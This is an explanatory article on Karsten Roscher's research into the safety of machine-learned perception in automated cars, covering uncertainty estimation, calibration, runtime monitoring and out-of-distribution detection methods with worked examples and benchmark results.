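# Karsten Roscher on the safety of machine-learned perception in automated driving

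## Who Karsten Roscher is and what problem he works on

Karsten Roscher is a computer scientist at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich, part of the Fraunhofer society, Germany's organisation for applied research. He works on the safety of systems that perceive their surroundings through neural networks, including those in automated cars. An automated car's perception function turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". The car brakes or steers based on that description. Developers now mostly use neural networks, which learn from example images, to process the camera data. No line of code in a network defines a pedestrian, so an inspector has no such definition to check. A network can also be wrong while reporting near certainty.

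Roscher holds that a safety-critical system may use such networks only if it recognises during operation when an output should not be trusted, and if a structured argument shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. He has published nearly all his work on the subject with co-authors, who share this position.

### Career

Roscher worked on wireless communication before he took up this problem. He studied computer science and electrical engineering at Ilmenau University of Technology and, according to his Fraunhofer IKS profile page, first worked on networked mobility at another Fraunhofer institute, ESK. There he researched how to deliver messages reliably and on time between cars that drive in and out of each other's range, partly with the help of machine learning.

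In March 2020 he took over the Dependable Perception & Imaging department at Fraunhofer IKS, which develops perception systems with partners in the car, rail, automation and medical industries. The date comes from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers that writes standards and runs courses, including one of his. SAE also describes him as active in German and European standardisation bodies, but it names no committee, so its description doesn't show which rules he has influenced.

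As of January 2026, his profile listed him as head of the Industrial Sensing Systems department. (Fraunhofer IKS lists him under the earlier title on the website of Robuscope, a free tool for testing image classifiers.) The newer department works mainly for factories. Fraunhofer IKS's *Industrial Sensors* describes the department's two areas as quality inspection by camera and person detection good enough to let robots work beside people without a fence. Much of the technical problem is the same as on the road, because a network must detect people in camera images so that the machine doesn't hit them. But a factory owner can decide who enters the hall and what they wear, which nobody can do for a street, so a result from the factory needs fresh evidence before it can be applied to driving.

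### What the public record can support

Karsten Roscher's entry in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, listed 34 conference papers in July 2024, all with co-authors. The first fourteen, from 2012 to 2020, are about communication between vehicles. The other twenty, all from 2020 or later, are about machine learning, including uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and the detection of people. Roscher is first author of three papers, all about vehicle networks. On the machine-learning papers his name usually comes last or next to last, where computer scientists tend to put the senior person who supervised the work. These papers are the best evidence of what he thinks about perception, but their findings belong to the whole group, and in many cases someone else probably did the daily work.

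Roscher is the sole author of a few works. One is a 2022 article in Fraunhofer IKS's German-language *Safe Intelligence Magazin* on training networks when data are scarce. He writes that general models trained on plentiful data soon reach their limits in practice when the data are much poorer or the conditions very specific, and that each company has to decide for itself what error rate or remaining risk it will accept. His examples come from manufacturing and medicine. This is sensible advice for a factory that sorts out defective parts, but hardly enough for a car maker, because the people on the street who bear the risk had no part in the decision. Fraunhofer IKS's 2021 publication list includes another solo work, a talk on visual inspection in the production of medical devices, as well as two patents with Josef Jiru and Bernhard Häfner on coordinating manoeuvres among vehicles. Neither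 the article nor the talk is about perception in cars.

His teaching and public speaking relate more closely to driving. On 15 February 2022 he and his colleague Simon Burton gave an online seminar on standards for safety-critical AI, which Fraunhofer IKS announced as *The role of standards for the future of AI* (2022). The announcement lists one programme for both speakers without dividing it between them. The institute's magazine reported that year that Burton was leading the work on a new ISO standard on AI and safety, but the joint seminar is not evidence that Roscher had that role. With Philipp Schleiss, another Fraunhofer researcher, Roscher also teaches SAE's course on the safety of machine learning, meant for automotive safety engineers who already know the existing standards. The course description, which is also an advertisement, shows what the two consider worth teaching.

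The podcast The Next Byte interviewed Roscher in September 2024 for a series that SAE sponsored. The episode is titled *Karsten Roscher & The Need For Safe AI (Interview)*. According to the timestamps in the producers' notes, nearly ten minutes went to how to detect what an AI does not know and why that is hard. The interview also covered the harm that chasing benchmarks can do to AI development, and how comfortable Roscher feels about using autonomous vehicles. The notes list the topics but not his answers, so they don't show what he thinks about them.

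On his profile page, Fraunhofer IKS describes Roscher's research as a combination of learning methods that give reliable models even from small amounts of data and runtime monitoring, in which a component watches the network during operation and warns the rest of the system when an output should not be trusted. The purpose is to "teach the AI models to doubt", a phrase the page puts in quotation marks, presumably because it is Roscher's own. His colleagues have worked on the same idea. Adrian Schwaiger wrote an article for the institute titled *How to teach an AI to question itself*. In 2019, before Roscher's first conference papers on the subject, Schwaiger, Maximilian Henne and Gereon Weiß published a paper on managing the uncertainty of AI-based perception.

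### How a network can be confident and wrong

Following one photograph through a network helps show why it might need such teaching. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Fraunhofer IKS's introductory article *Uncertainties we can rely on* describes neural networks as highly complex nested functions, meaning that the network passes these numbers through a long series of steps, each using the results of the one before. At each step it multiplies the numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums. The last step yields one raw score per category.

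Take a network that knows only two categories, cat and dog. The usual way to turn its raw scores, $z_{\text{cat}}$ and $z_{\text{dog}}$, into a confidence score between 0 and 1 is

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{cat}}}}{e^{z_{\text{cat}}} + e^{z_{\text{dog}}}}$$

and likewise for dog. If a picture produces a raw score of 6 for cat and 1 for dog, the confidence scores come out at about 0.993 and 0.007. They add up to 1 and look exactly like probabilities. Fraunhofer IKS warns against reading them that way, and the reason lies in the training. During training the computer goes through thousands of labelled pictures and adjusts the weights so that the confidence score of the correct label rises. That is all the procedure aims at. It includes no check that, among the pictures with a score of 0.993, the network is right 993 times in a thousand. The usual training objective also keeps improving,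 if only slightly, as the score for a correct label climbs from 0.99 to 0.999, so training goes on pushing scores towards 1 after the network has the answer right. The institute's article adds that some changes in the design and training of networks have made them perform better in general while driving their confidence too high. Engineers call the agreement between confidence and accuracy calibration, and these networks are poorly calibrated.

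The institute gives the example of a network trained only on dogs and domestic cats. If it is then shown a picture of a jaguar, it will probably output "domestic cat" with a very high confidence score, since a jaguar looks much more like a cat than like a dog.

This happens because only the difference between the raw scores affects the formula's result. Scores of −2 for cat and −7 for dog, which would roughly mean that the picture fits neither category well, give the same 0.993 as before. The confidence score only compares cat with dog, and the network has no third output for "neither". Training it on more pictures of cats and dogs would make it better at telling them apart but would not add that output.

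A perception function in a car has a harder job than sorting photographs, because it must also find the objects. Fraunhofer IKS's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes the output of such a detector as a rectangular box around each object, a category such as pedestrian, car or truck, and a confidence score. The institute calls the score a measure of how likely the category is to be correct, but warns against that reading in its other article. The warning is the better guide. The score may have been meant to measure that likelihood, but engineers have to test each network to see whether it does.

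The institute's equivalent example for driving is a person in a costume or an unusual pose. The car has a fraction of a second to decide whether the thing ahead is a person, and Fraunhofer IKS considers it quite possible that the network will fail to recognize a human being and cause an accident. Unlike the jaguar, which belongs to a category the network never learned, this person belongs to the most important category it did learn but looks unlike the examples. The error may also take another form. A detector normally discards every candidate box whose confidence score falls below some threshold, so a missed pedestrian may leave no box at all, and the rest of the car then has no score to treat as unreliable.

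The institute's article doesn't say how often this happens, and the costume is an illustration rather than a recorded accident. The pose is better supported. *Dependable Person Detection*, a Fraunhofer IKS leaflet about robots in factories, reports that algorithms which detect people very accurately in general get worse or fail completely when something partly hides the person or the body is in an unusual posture. According to the article on pedestrians, safety engineers would expect, for example, a detection rate of over 99 percent, and the networks that the institute was then examining, in a German research project with 28 partners, did not reach it. The article does not specify whether the rate applies to each image or to each pedestrian. That makes a large difference, because a car's camera photographs the same pedestrian many times as the car approaches, and the car may need to detect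 the pedestrian in only some of those images to brake in time.

Attackers can also cause confident errors deliberately, by making tiny, targeted changes to an image. Many networks will then output whatever category the attacker wants with a very high confidence score. The institute illustrates this with a picture of a panda that is classified as a "monkey" after faint noise is added. Unlike these errors, the one caused by the carnival costume can happen without an attacker.

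### Malfunctions and other hazards

Car makers had well-developed safety rules before neural networks arrived. The main one is ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety. In slides for an engineering webinar, Fraunhofer IKS (2022) defined functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunction may be a random hardware error or a systematic error, which is a mistake built into the hardware or software. For example, a memory chip in a control unit might fail, so that the command to brake never reaches the brakes. ISO 26262 covers this kind of hazard, and engineers deal with it by looking for the ways each part can fail and adding checks or a backup part.

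ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned. Such a hazard can arise in automated emergency braking, which *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses as an example of machine learning in a safety-critical function. If a person in a bulky costume steps into the road, the camera may deliver a sharp picture, the chip may calculate correctly and the software may run as written, yet the network may not detect a pedestrian, and the car drives on. No part of the car is defective, but the function as designed was not good enough for the situation.

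Much of what can go wrong with a perception network is of this second sort. In the same slides, Fraunhofer IKS listed what has changed since the traditional approach took shape: systems operate in wide and unpredictable surroundings, sensors and signal processing are noisy and inexact, and developers use machine learning or rules of thumb. Each of these can produce a hazard in a car with no broken part, and automated driving on a street involves all of them.

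Roscher's case therefore has to answer three questions. The first is whether a network can produce an uncertainty estimate that is high when its prediction is likely to be wrong. The second is whether the network, or a monitor beside it, can detect an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the network's training data. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, since a network could have accurate confidence scores for every cat and dog and still fail on a jaguar. The third is what would prove the whole system acceptable with the errors that remain, since no monitor will catch every error. In *Safety Assurance*, Fraunhofer IKS phrases this last question as "When is a system safe enough?" People, not the network, have to answer it with a safety argument, a chain of claims each backed by evidence.

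## Uncertainty estimates as a safety mechanism

An uncertainty estimate makes a car safer only if another part of the car acts on it. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning with Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger et al., 2020), which Roscher co-wrote, describes how this could work. The network takes a camera image and outputs a prediction and a confidence score, which a separate system, the "safety envelope", monitors. The car uses the prediction if the score is above a threshold that engineers have set in advance. Otherwise, it ignores the network and switches to a simpler fallback that engineers have verified to be safe.

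*Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a Fraunhofer IKS white paper by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, describes the fallback. Roscher is not an author. The fallback uses classical methods that don't learn from data, and it only has to manage a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping on the hard shoulder of a motorway. That is safer than driving on blindly, but it still carries some risk, and nobody would buy a car that did it every few minutes. So the confidence estimate has to be low for wrong predictions without also being low for many right ones.

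### Noise and missing knowledge

A prediction can be unreliable for two reasons. The image may be poor because the sensor is noisy or fast motion has blurred it. Henne and colleagues call this data (aleatoric) uncertainty in their white paper, and more training data won't remove it. Or the image may be sharp but show something the training data hardly covered, such as the pedestrian in a carnival costume. This is model (epistemic) uncertainty, and more pictures of people in costumes would reduce it.

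The car should be careful with either kind of uncertainty, but engineers need to tell the two apart to decide whether to buy a better camera or collect more pictures. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), a paper on networks that label every pixel of an image, lists whether this can be done among the fundamental questions that research has left unanswered.

### How a network produces an estimate

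The estimate that needs the least computation is the confidence score the network already outputs, because it takes only one pass of the image through the network. This score comes from the softmax function, the formula that turned the raw scores for cat and dog into 0.993 and 0.007, and it is often too high.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, builds on a common training technique. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so that no prediction hangs on a few connections. Engineers normally turn it off once training is over. In the Monte Carlo version they leave it on and send the same image through the network $T$ times, each time with different parts missing. They then average the confidence scores $p_1, \dots, p_T$ and measure their spread:

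$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - \bar{p})^2$$

If three passes give "pedestrian" scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91, the prediction barely depends on which parts are missing. Scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.70 would be a warning that the prediction may be unreliable.

A deep ensemble replaces the one damaged network with several complete ones. Engineers train perhaps five networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and average their outputs. The networks should agree where the training data settle the answer, but may give different answers elsewhere. They can also agree on a wrong answer, because all five learned from the same pictures.

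Both methods slow the computation by a factor equal to the number of passes, as the white paper by Henne and colleagues points out. An ensemble also needs memory for several sets of weights, which Intel Deutschland's project report, *Safewahr Abschlussbericht*, names as an obstacle. In the 2020 benchmark, Henne and colleagues found that five ensemble members gave good results and seven slightly better ones, while dropout needed 10 to 20 passes and still improved a little at 100. If one pass took 10 milliseconds, a hypothetical figure, and the chip had to run the passes one after another, seven passes would take 70 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre. A hundred passes would take a second, in which the car travels 14 metres. A bigger chip could run the passes in parallel, but it would make every car more expensive and use more power.

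This is why the benchmark also covered methods that need a single pass. In one of them, learned confidence, the network gets a second output $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the computer mixes the network's prediction $p_i$ for each category with the correct answer $y_i$:

$$p'_i = c\,p_i + (1-c)\,y_i, \qquad L = -\sum_i y_i \log p'_i - \lambda \log c$$

A low $c$ mixes in more of the correct answer, which lowers the first part of the loss $L$ (the quantity that training minimizes). It also raises the second part, by an amount that depends on the factor $\lambda$. Over many images, training therefore lowers $c$ mainly where the network's own prediction would have been bad. The other single-pass method, evidential deep learning, has the network output an amount of evidence for each category, and little total evidence means high uncertainty.

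### Uncertainty about where an object is

A detector can put the right label on a box in the wrong place, so the car also needs an estimate of how reliable the position is. Using an ensemble of detectors complicates this because each detector outputs its own set of boxes, and software has to group the boxes that belong to the same object and merge each group into one box.

*Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection* (Schmoeller Roza, Henne and colleagues, 2020, with Roscher as third author) compares ways of merging the boxes predicted by several models and of estimating their uncertainty. It also tests whether the softmax score or an estimated variance, a measure of how far a box's position may be off, is the better guide to the quality of a detection. The results favoured the variance, but merging boxes by variance gave no significant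 improvement over merging them by confidence in this setup. The choice of uncertainty estimation method made more difference.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Object Detection*, a Fraunhofer institute article that cites the paper, describes a test of the first point on KITTI, a collection of road scenes recorded from a car. The researchers compared the ordinary version of a small detector, EfficientDet-D0, with a version trained to output a variance for each box coordinate. For each box they computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the area the two cover together, so an IoU of 1 is a perfect fit. High variance went with low IoU more reliably than low confidence did. Among the badly placed boxes, confidence scores were spread almost evenly, so they gave hardly any warning of a bad position. The version that outputs variances needs only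 one pass, which makes it attractive for a car.

Mean average precision (mAP), the usual benchmark score, counts a box as a hit once its IoU passes a threshold, often 0.5, so a box that only just passes scores the same as a perfect one. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues saw the gains from better uncertainty estimates only in probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which heavily penalises a detector for assigning high probability to pixels outside the object. A developer who optimises only mAP has little reason to improve the uncertainty estimates.

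The work has had some use outside the institute. *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022), which gets several sets of detections from one network to save computing time, merges boxes by simple averaging because that method had performed best overall in Schmoeller Roza and colleagues' comparison.

### Accepted and wrong

The 2020 benchmark is the closest Roscher and his co-authors come to measuring the safety mechanism. Around the same time, Aravantinos and Schlicht complained in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that researchers often cite safety as a reason for uncertainty estimation but seldom explain the connection precisely. Henne and colleagues defined it with two metrics. The remaining error rate is the share of all images on which the network is wrong but its confidence is above the threshold. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all images on which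 the network is right and its confidence is above the threshold. Safety requires a low remaining error rate, but the remaining accuracy rate should also be high so that the car doesn't spend much of its time in fallback.

In an invented example, a network classifies 1,000 images, 920 correctly and 80 wrongly. The threshold rejects 50 of the correct predictions and 50 of the wrong ones. Of the 1,000 images, 30 are then accepted and wrong, which gives a remaining error rate of 3%, and 870 are accepted and right, which gives a remaining accuracy rate of 87%. The table adds invented results for a lower and a higher threshold.

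| Threshold | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Accepted and wrong | Accepted and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 25 | 55 (5.5%) | 910 (91%) |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 30 (3%) | 870 (87%) |
| High | 150 | 65 | 15 (1.5%) | 770 (77%) |

Raising the threshold from low to middle catches 25 more errors but rejects 40 more correct predictions. Raising it from middle to high catches another 15 errors and rejects another 100 correct predictions. The easiest errors are caught first, and catching each further error reduces availability more.

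The authors trained a simple six-layer network and a deeper one, VGG16, on three public image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of ten kinds of things such as cars and dogs (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs. Deep ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three. On the digits, the remaining error rate fell from 0.3% to below 0.1% with almost no downside, although the authors warn that such differences amount to only a handful of images.

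CIFAR-10 was much harder. The remaining error rate could fall from almost 12% to 2%, but only if a remaining accuracy rate of 75% was acceptable. Without a threshold, about 88% of the predictions would have been correct. At the 2% error rate, the system rejected about 23 of every 100 images, including about 13 it had classified correctly. A car can't brake for every fourth image, so it would have to combine the estimates from several images in a row, which the benchmark didn't test.

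Learned confidence performed well on CIFAR-10, ranking second. Evidential deep learning didn't train properly on the traffic signs, so the authors left it out of those results. Plain softmax did better than they had expected, especially on the signs, which they attributed to the small network. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the softmax score was clearly worse at filtering out errors. They had good reason to prefer the small network, which was closer in size to those used in embedded systems, but the main results overstate how well the softmax score works with larger networks.

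Dropout had a more worrying problem with VGG16, where the repeated passes gave almost identical outputs. The authors suspect that the large network had learned many redundant routes to the same answer, so switching some off changed almost nothing. A monitor based only on the spread of the outputs would have classed both wrong and right predictions as certain.

Participants at the SafeAI workshop, where the paper appeared, voted it joint best paper. The metric is a real advance on plain accuracy, but it gives all errors equal weight. The paper opens with a pedestrian classified with high confidence as a static object, and this counts as much in the remaining error rate as mistaking one speed limit for another. The metric can also only evaluate predictions, so it can't be applied directly to a pedestrian for whom the detector produced no box.

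### Calibration and how a detector loses it

A threshold of 0.9 is easier to choose if a score of 0.9 really means that 90% of such predictions are right. Engineers measure how far a network is from this with the expected calibration error. They sort $N$ predictions into $M$ groups (bins) by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the share that is right in each bin $B_m$ with the average confidence there:

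$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If half the predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 but are right 80% of the time, and the other half have an average confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A low calibration error isn't enough for safety. A network that gave every image a score of 0.92 and was right on 92% of them would have an error of zero, but no threshold could separate its mistakes from its correct predictions.

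In the benchmark, ensembles were the best calibrated on CIFAR-10. Learned confidence and evidential deep learning produced scores that were too low. Scores that are too low are safer than scores that are too high, but they send the car into fallback more often.

Detectors add a further complication because they first produce a large number of overlapping boxes, many of them around the same person. A clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, then keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it too much. In *From Black-box to White-box* (Schwaiger, Henne et al., 2021), Roscher and colleagues from Fraunhofer IKS and Ruhr West University of Applied Sciences measured calibration before and after this step. They used two pre-trained detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, on everyday photographs from the COCO collection, and looked only at the category "person". Their measure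 applies the same formula to boxes, with precision (the share of boxes that match a real person) in place of accuracy. It can also bin the boxes by position and size.

The table shows their results for confidence alone, counting a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.6. "Recalibrated" means the authors corrected the scores with histogram binning, which replaces each score with the precision of boxes with similar scores in a separate part of the data.

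| Detector | Boxes | Calibration error | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, before suppression | 37,355 | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, after suppression | 4,496 | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| RetinaNet, before suppression | 117,292 | 23.1% | 1.0% |
| RetinaNet, after suppression | 4,229 | 20.9% | 1.7% |

Suppression doubled the error of Faster R-CNN and made it strongly overconfident. This can happen when, for example, ten boxes with a score of 0.8 surround a real person and one box with the same score sits on a lamppost. Before suppression, ten of the eleven boxes are right. Suppression leaves one box on each, so only half are right, but the scores stay the same. RetinaNet behaved differently. Its training gives less weight to examples it already gets right, which keeps its scores low, and before suppression they were far too low.

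Both detectors ended up overconfident when the authors recalibrated the raw boxes before applying suppression. The authors left open how best to fit calibration into a detector and suggested trying the merging methods from the box-merging paper. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) later proposed a calibration that accounts for the overlap between boxes and replaces suppression. Until a car maker adopts such a method, it makes sense to calibrate the boxes that the car will use. The 1.6% and 1.7% suggest that this works well on familiar data.

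Even then, the error depends on how much a box must overlap the true one to count as correct. The raw boxes of Faster R-CNN had an error of 4.6% at an IoU of 0.6 but 13.1% at 0.75. Schwaiger and colleagues also found larger errors near the edges of the image, perhaps because the frame cuts people off there. Recalibration removed most of this extra error. Teams developing automated driving should still check for it, since a person who steps into the road from the side first appears at the edge.

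### Roscher's later view

By 2024 Roscher was recommending uncertainty estimates for AI systems in general. *The Role of Uncertainty Quantification for Trustworthy AI* (Deuschel, Foltyn and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter he wrote with three researchers from another Fraunhofer institute, describes how every stage of development, from collecting data and choosing a model to training, evaluating and deploying it, involves assumptions that can introduce uncertainty. It advises developers to estimate "the belief in the correctness of a model's output" to increase confidence in the system and to comply with the EU AI Act.

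They divide the methods into those that work on the data, those that change the network's architecture, and those that engineers apply after training. Learned confidence belongs to the second group because it adds an output to the network, and histogram binning belongs to the third. The grouping is practical because a company that buys a finished network can't change its architecture and may only be able to use the methods applied after training. They recommend uncertainty estimates to help people judge an output, but don't claim that the estimates make the system safe.

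### When conditions change

All the good results above come from test images much like those the engineers used for training or calibration. Suppose histogram binning changes a raw score of 0.8 to 0.7 because 70% of the boxes with that score are right in daylight. If only half of such boxes are right at night, the corrected score is still 0.7. Henne and colleagues acknowledge in their white paper that a network is calibrated relative to a particular dataset, and that the calibration no longer holds for inputs too dissimilar to it. The remaining error rate has the same weakness, since a threshold that leaves 3% accepted and wrong on the test images may leave far more in the rain.

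The car can't discover this itself, because nobody labels the images while it drives. According to *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025), which covers networks that predict quantities such as a position, safety-critical applications still make little use of uncertainty estimates, partly because the estimates are hard to judge. Results from Robuscope, the institute's online testing tool, also apply only to the images on which the test was based.

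Later comparisons on object detectors only partly support the 2020 ranking. A project with a scholarship from netidee, an Austrian funding programme, tested four approaches to uncertainty in object detection on six datasets with eight metrics. netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025) reports the surprising result that the simplest of the four performed best. In the 2020 benchmark, the other methods had nearly always beaten the simplest one, plain softmax. In a Heidelberg thesis, Mielke tested deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout in YOLOv8, a more modern detector, on COCO photographs with artificial corruptions. Ensembles were more robust than dropout, which worked only when a large part of the detector's final stage was switched off.

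Ensembles beat dropout in the thesis, as they had in the benchmark, but the netidee result shows that a more elaborate method need not give a detector better estimates. A car maker would have to show on its own detector that several passes improve the estimates enough to justify the extra computation. Even a method that does better than the alternatives may not be reliable enough to decide when a car should brake.

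In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022), Sicking, Akila and colleagues from Fraunhofer IAIS, Volkswagen and other organisations propose that engineers first define what the uncertainty estimate has to achieve in the application, and only then choose a method. They should then test it, especially on safety-critical scenes and on the transition from familiar to unfamiliar data. For a car, this requires labelled images from night, rain and low sun, and a separate measurement of the remaining error rate in each condition. If the engineers set one threshold strict enough for the worst of these conditions, the car will also reject more good predictions on a clear day.

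## Detecting what the network was not trained on

Suppose a sofa has fallen off a lorry onto the road. The perception function was trained to find cars, pedestrians and traffic signs, so it has no category for a sofa, however sharp the image is. It may label the sofa "car" with a high confidence score, just as the network for cats and dogs would probably call a jaguar a cat. Or it may output no box at all, because training teaches an object detector to treat everything without a label as background. A missing box is usually more dangerous, since the vehicle will at least try to avoid an object it has labelled as a car.

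For the sofa, every label the network can output is wrong, so an uncertainty estimate should always be high. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2020), Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, with Roscher as last author, tested several uncertainty methods for this on image classifiers. The methods caught some of the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but the team concluded that the methods weren't sufficient on their own for reliable detection. In the same year, Roscher and other colleagues had found deep ensembles good at filtering out ordinary errors, so success at that task evidently doesn't carry over to OOD detection.

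Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, give a mathematical reason why confidence scores can rise as inputs become less like the training data. Many networks use a rule called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Far from the training data, the raw scores of such a network change at a constant rate as the input moves further in one direction. If the two raw scores in a two-category network differ by 2, the confidence score is 0.88. Three times as far out, the difference may have grown to 6 and the confidence score to 0.998. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, see no simple fix as long as a network trains only on the familiar categories.

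### Two measures of detection

An OOD detector gives each input a score $s$, which should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. The most common measure of its quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x_{\text{unfamiliar}}) > s(x_{\text{familiar}})\bigr)$$

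Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a car has to use one, so the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate is closer to practice. Engineers set the threshold so that the detector catches, say, 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, and then measure the share of familiar inputs that also set off the alarm. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a camera that takes ten images a second would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average.

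An out-of-distribution detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high false-positive rate. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested three such detectors on a simulated robot arm. One had an average AUROC of 0.90 but an average false-positive rate of 43%.

### Distance from the known categories

After the study of uncertainty methods, Roscher and his co-authors turned to embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a network condenses an image shortly before it computes the raw scores. Images of the same category usually have similar embeddings, so an image whose embedding is far from those of all the known categories may show something the network was not trained on.

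Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021), in *OODformer*, with Roscher as third author, took the embedding from a vision transformer. This type of network cuts the image into small squares and works out how each relates to all the others. For each category $c$, the authors computed the average embedding $\mu_c$ of the training images and a matrix $\Sigma_c$ that describes how those images vary. The distance of a new image with embedding $f(x)$ is then

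$$D_c(x) = (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

When measuring an image's distance to a category, the method gives more weight to deviations in directions where the category's own images vary little. It classifies an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its distance to the nearest category is above one threshold or its confidence score is below another.

The network was trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and tested on whether it could recognise pictures from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other categories, as unfamiliar. The distance gave an AUROC of 98.6%, against 93.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison. With the datasets swapped, it gave 96.1% against 78.3%.

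These are large gains, but the transformer had already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, before it saw CIFAR-10, so many of the supposedly unfamiliar things were probably not new to it. ResNet-50, an older type of network, reached 89.9% on the first task after ImageNet training. A small transformer trained only on the standard version of ImageNet reached 96.6%, so the type of network does seem to matter. The test's definition of unfamiliar is a bigger problem for a car maker. CIFAR-10 has a category "truck", but a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 counts as OOD, even though a car that mistook a pickup for a truck would be in little danger.

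*Is it all a cluster game?* (Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues, 2022), again with Roscher as third author, compared three ways of training the network, several ways of grouping the embeddings into clusters, and different distances and thresholds. Two of the training methods were contrastive, which pull the embeddings of similar images together and push others apart. The contrastive method that used no category labels worked best when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and had to detect images from CIFAR-100, with all the CIFAR-10 images treated as a single cluster. When the datasets were swapped, ordinary training with one cluster per category worked best.

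The widest cluster was almost 2.5 times as wide as the narrowest, which suggested giving each its own threshold, but a single threshold for all clusters did slightly better in most cases. The paper reports "no clear winner" and calls for studies with real images from cars, medicine and industry. This makes it hard for an engineer to choose a method, because the best one depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up, and nobody knows that in advance.

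### PROWL

All these tests used pictures that show one thing each. On a street, the monitor also has to find the unknown object among buildings, trees and parked cars. *Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called PROWL (prototype-based OOD detection without labels). Roscher is the fifth of six authors.

PROWL uses DINOv2, a network that other researchers trained on 142 million images without any labels. DINOv2 turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, its features, and patches that show similar things get similar features. PROWL leaves this network unchanged and adds a list of the categories a car should know, here the 19 of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from a car's camera. For each category, it takes between 5 and 20 examples whose outlines people have already marked. It averages the features inside each outline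 to get one prototype, so each category has a small set of prototypes.

PROWL then compares every patch of a new image with all the prototypes and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Each pixel keeps its highest similarity $v$, and PROWL converts this into an unfamiliarity score:

$$w = 1 - \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

If the similarities run from 0.2 to 0.9, a pixel with a similarity of 0.8 gets a score of 0.14 and one with 0.3 gets 0.86. Pixels scoring above a threshold, 0.55 by default, count as unknown. The minimum and maximum appear to come from the same image. If so, the least familiar pixel always scores 1, and PROWL would mark something as unknown even on an ordinary street.

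To reduce such false alarms, PROWL uses CutLER, another network that learned without labels, to outline objects of any kind that stand out in the image. PROWL declares an object unknown if most of the pixels inside its outline are above the threshold. A few stray pixels on a wall then no longer cause a false alarm, and the car gets the outline of a whole object.

PROWL was tested on three sets of road images. RoadAnomaly shows large unexpected objects such as a carriage or a helicopter, Fishyscapes Static has objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes, and RoadObstacle has small obstacles on the road ahead. Maskomaly, the main competing method, was trained on Cityscapes images that people had fully labelled. Both numbers in the table are percentages. The first is the average precision, which is high if the pixels a method marks as unknown belong to unknown objects, and the second is the false-positive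 rate.

| Images | PROWL alone | PROWL with CutLER | Maskomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 46.0 / 26.6 | 75.3 / 1.8 | 70.9 / 11.9 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 61.1 / 20.3 | 70.3 / 8.2 | 69.5 / 14.4 |
| RoadObstacle | 11.1 / 47.0 | 73.5 / 5.6 | 1.0 / 92.1 |

These results are impressive for a method that never trained on the driving images, but they depend heavily on CutLER, without which PROWL nearly fails on small obstacles. Other methods in the comparison have higher precision on the first two sets. The best reached 85.4% on RoadAnomaly, with the help of sample OOD objects during training, and 92.1% on Fishyscapes Static.

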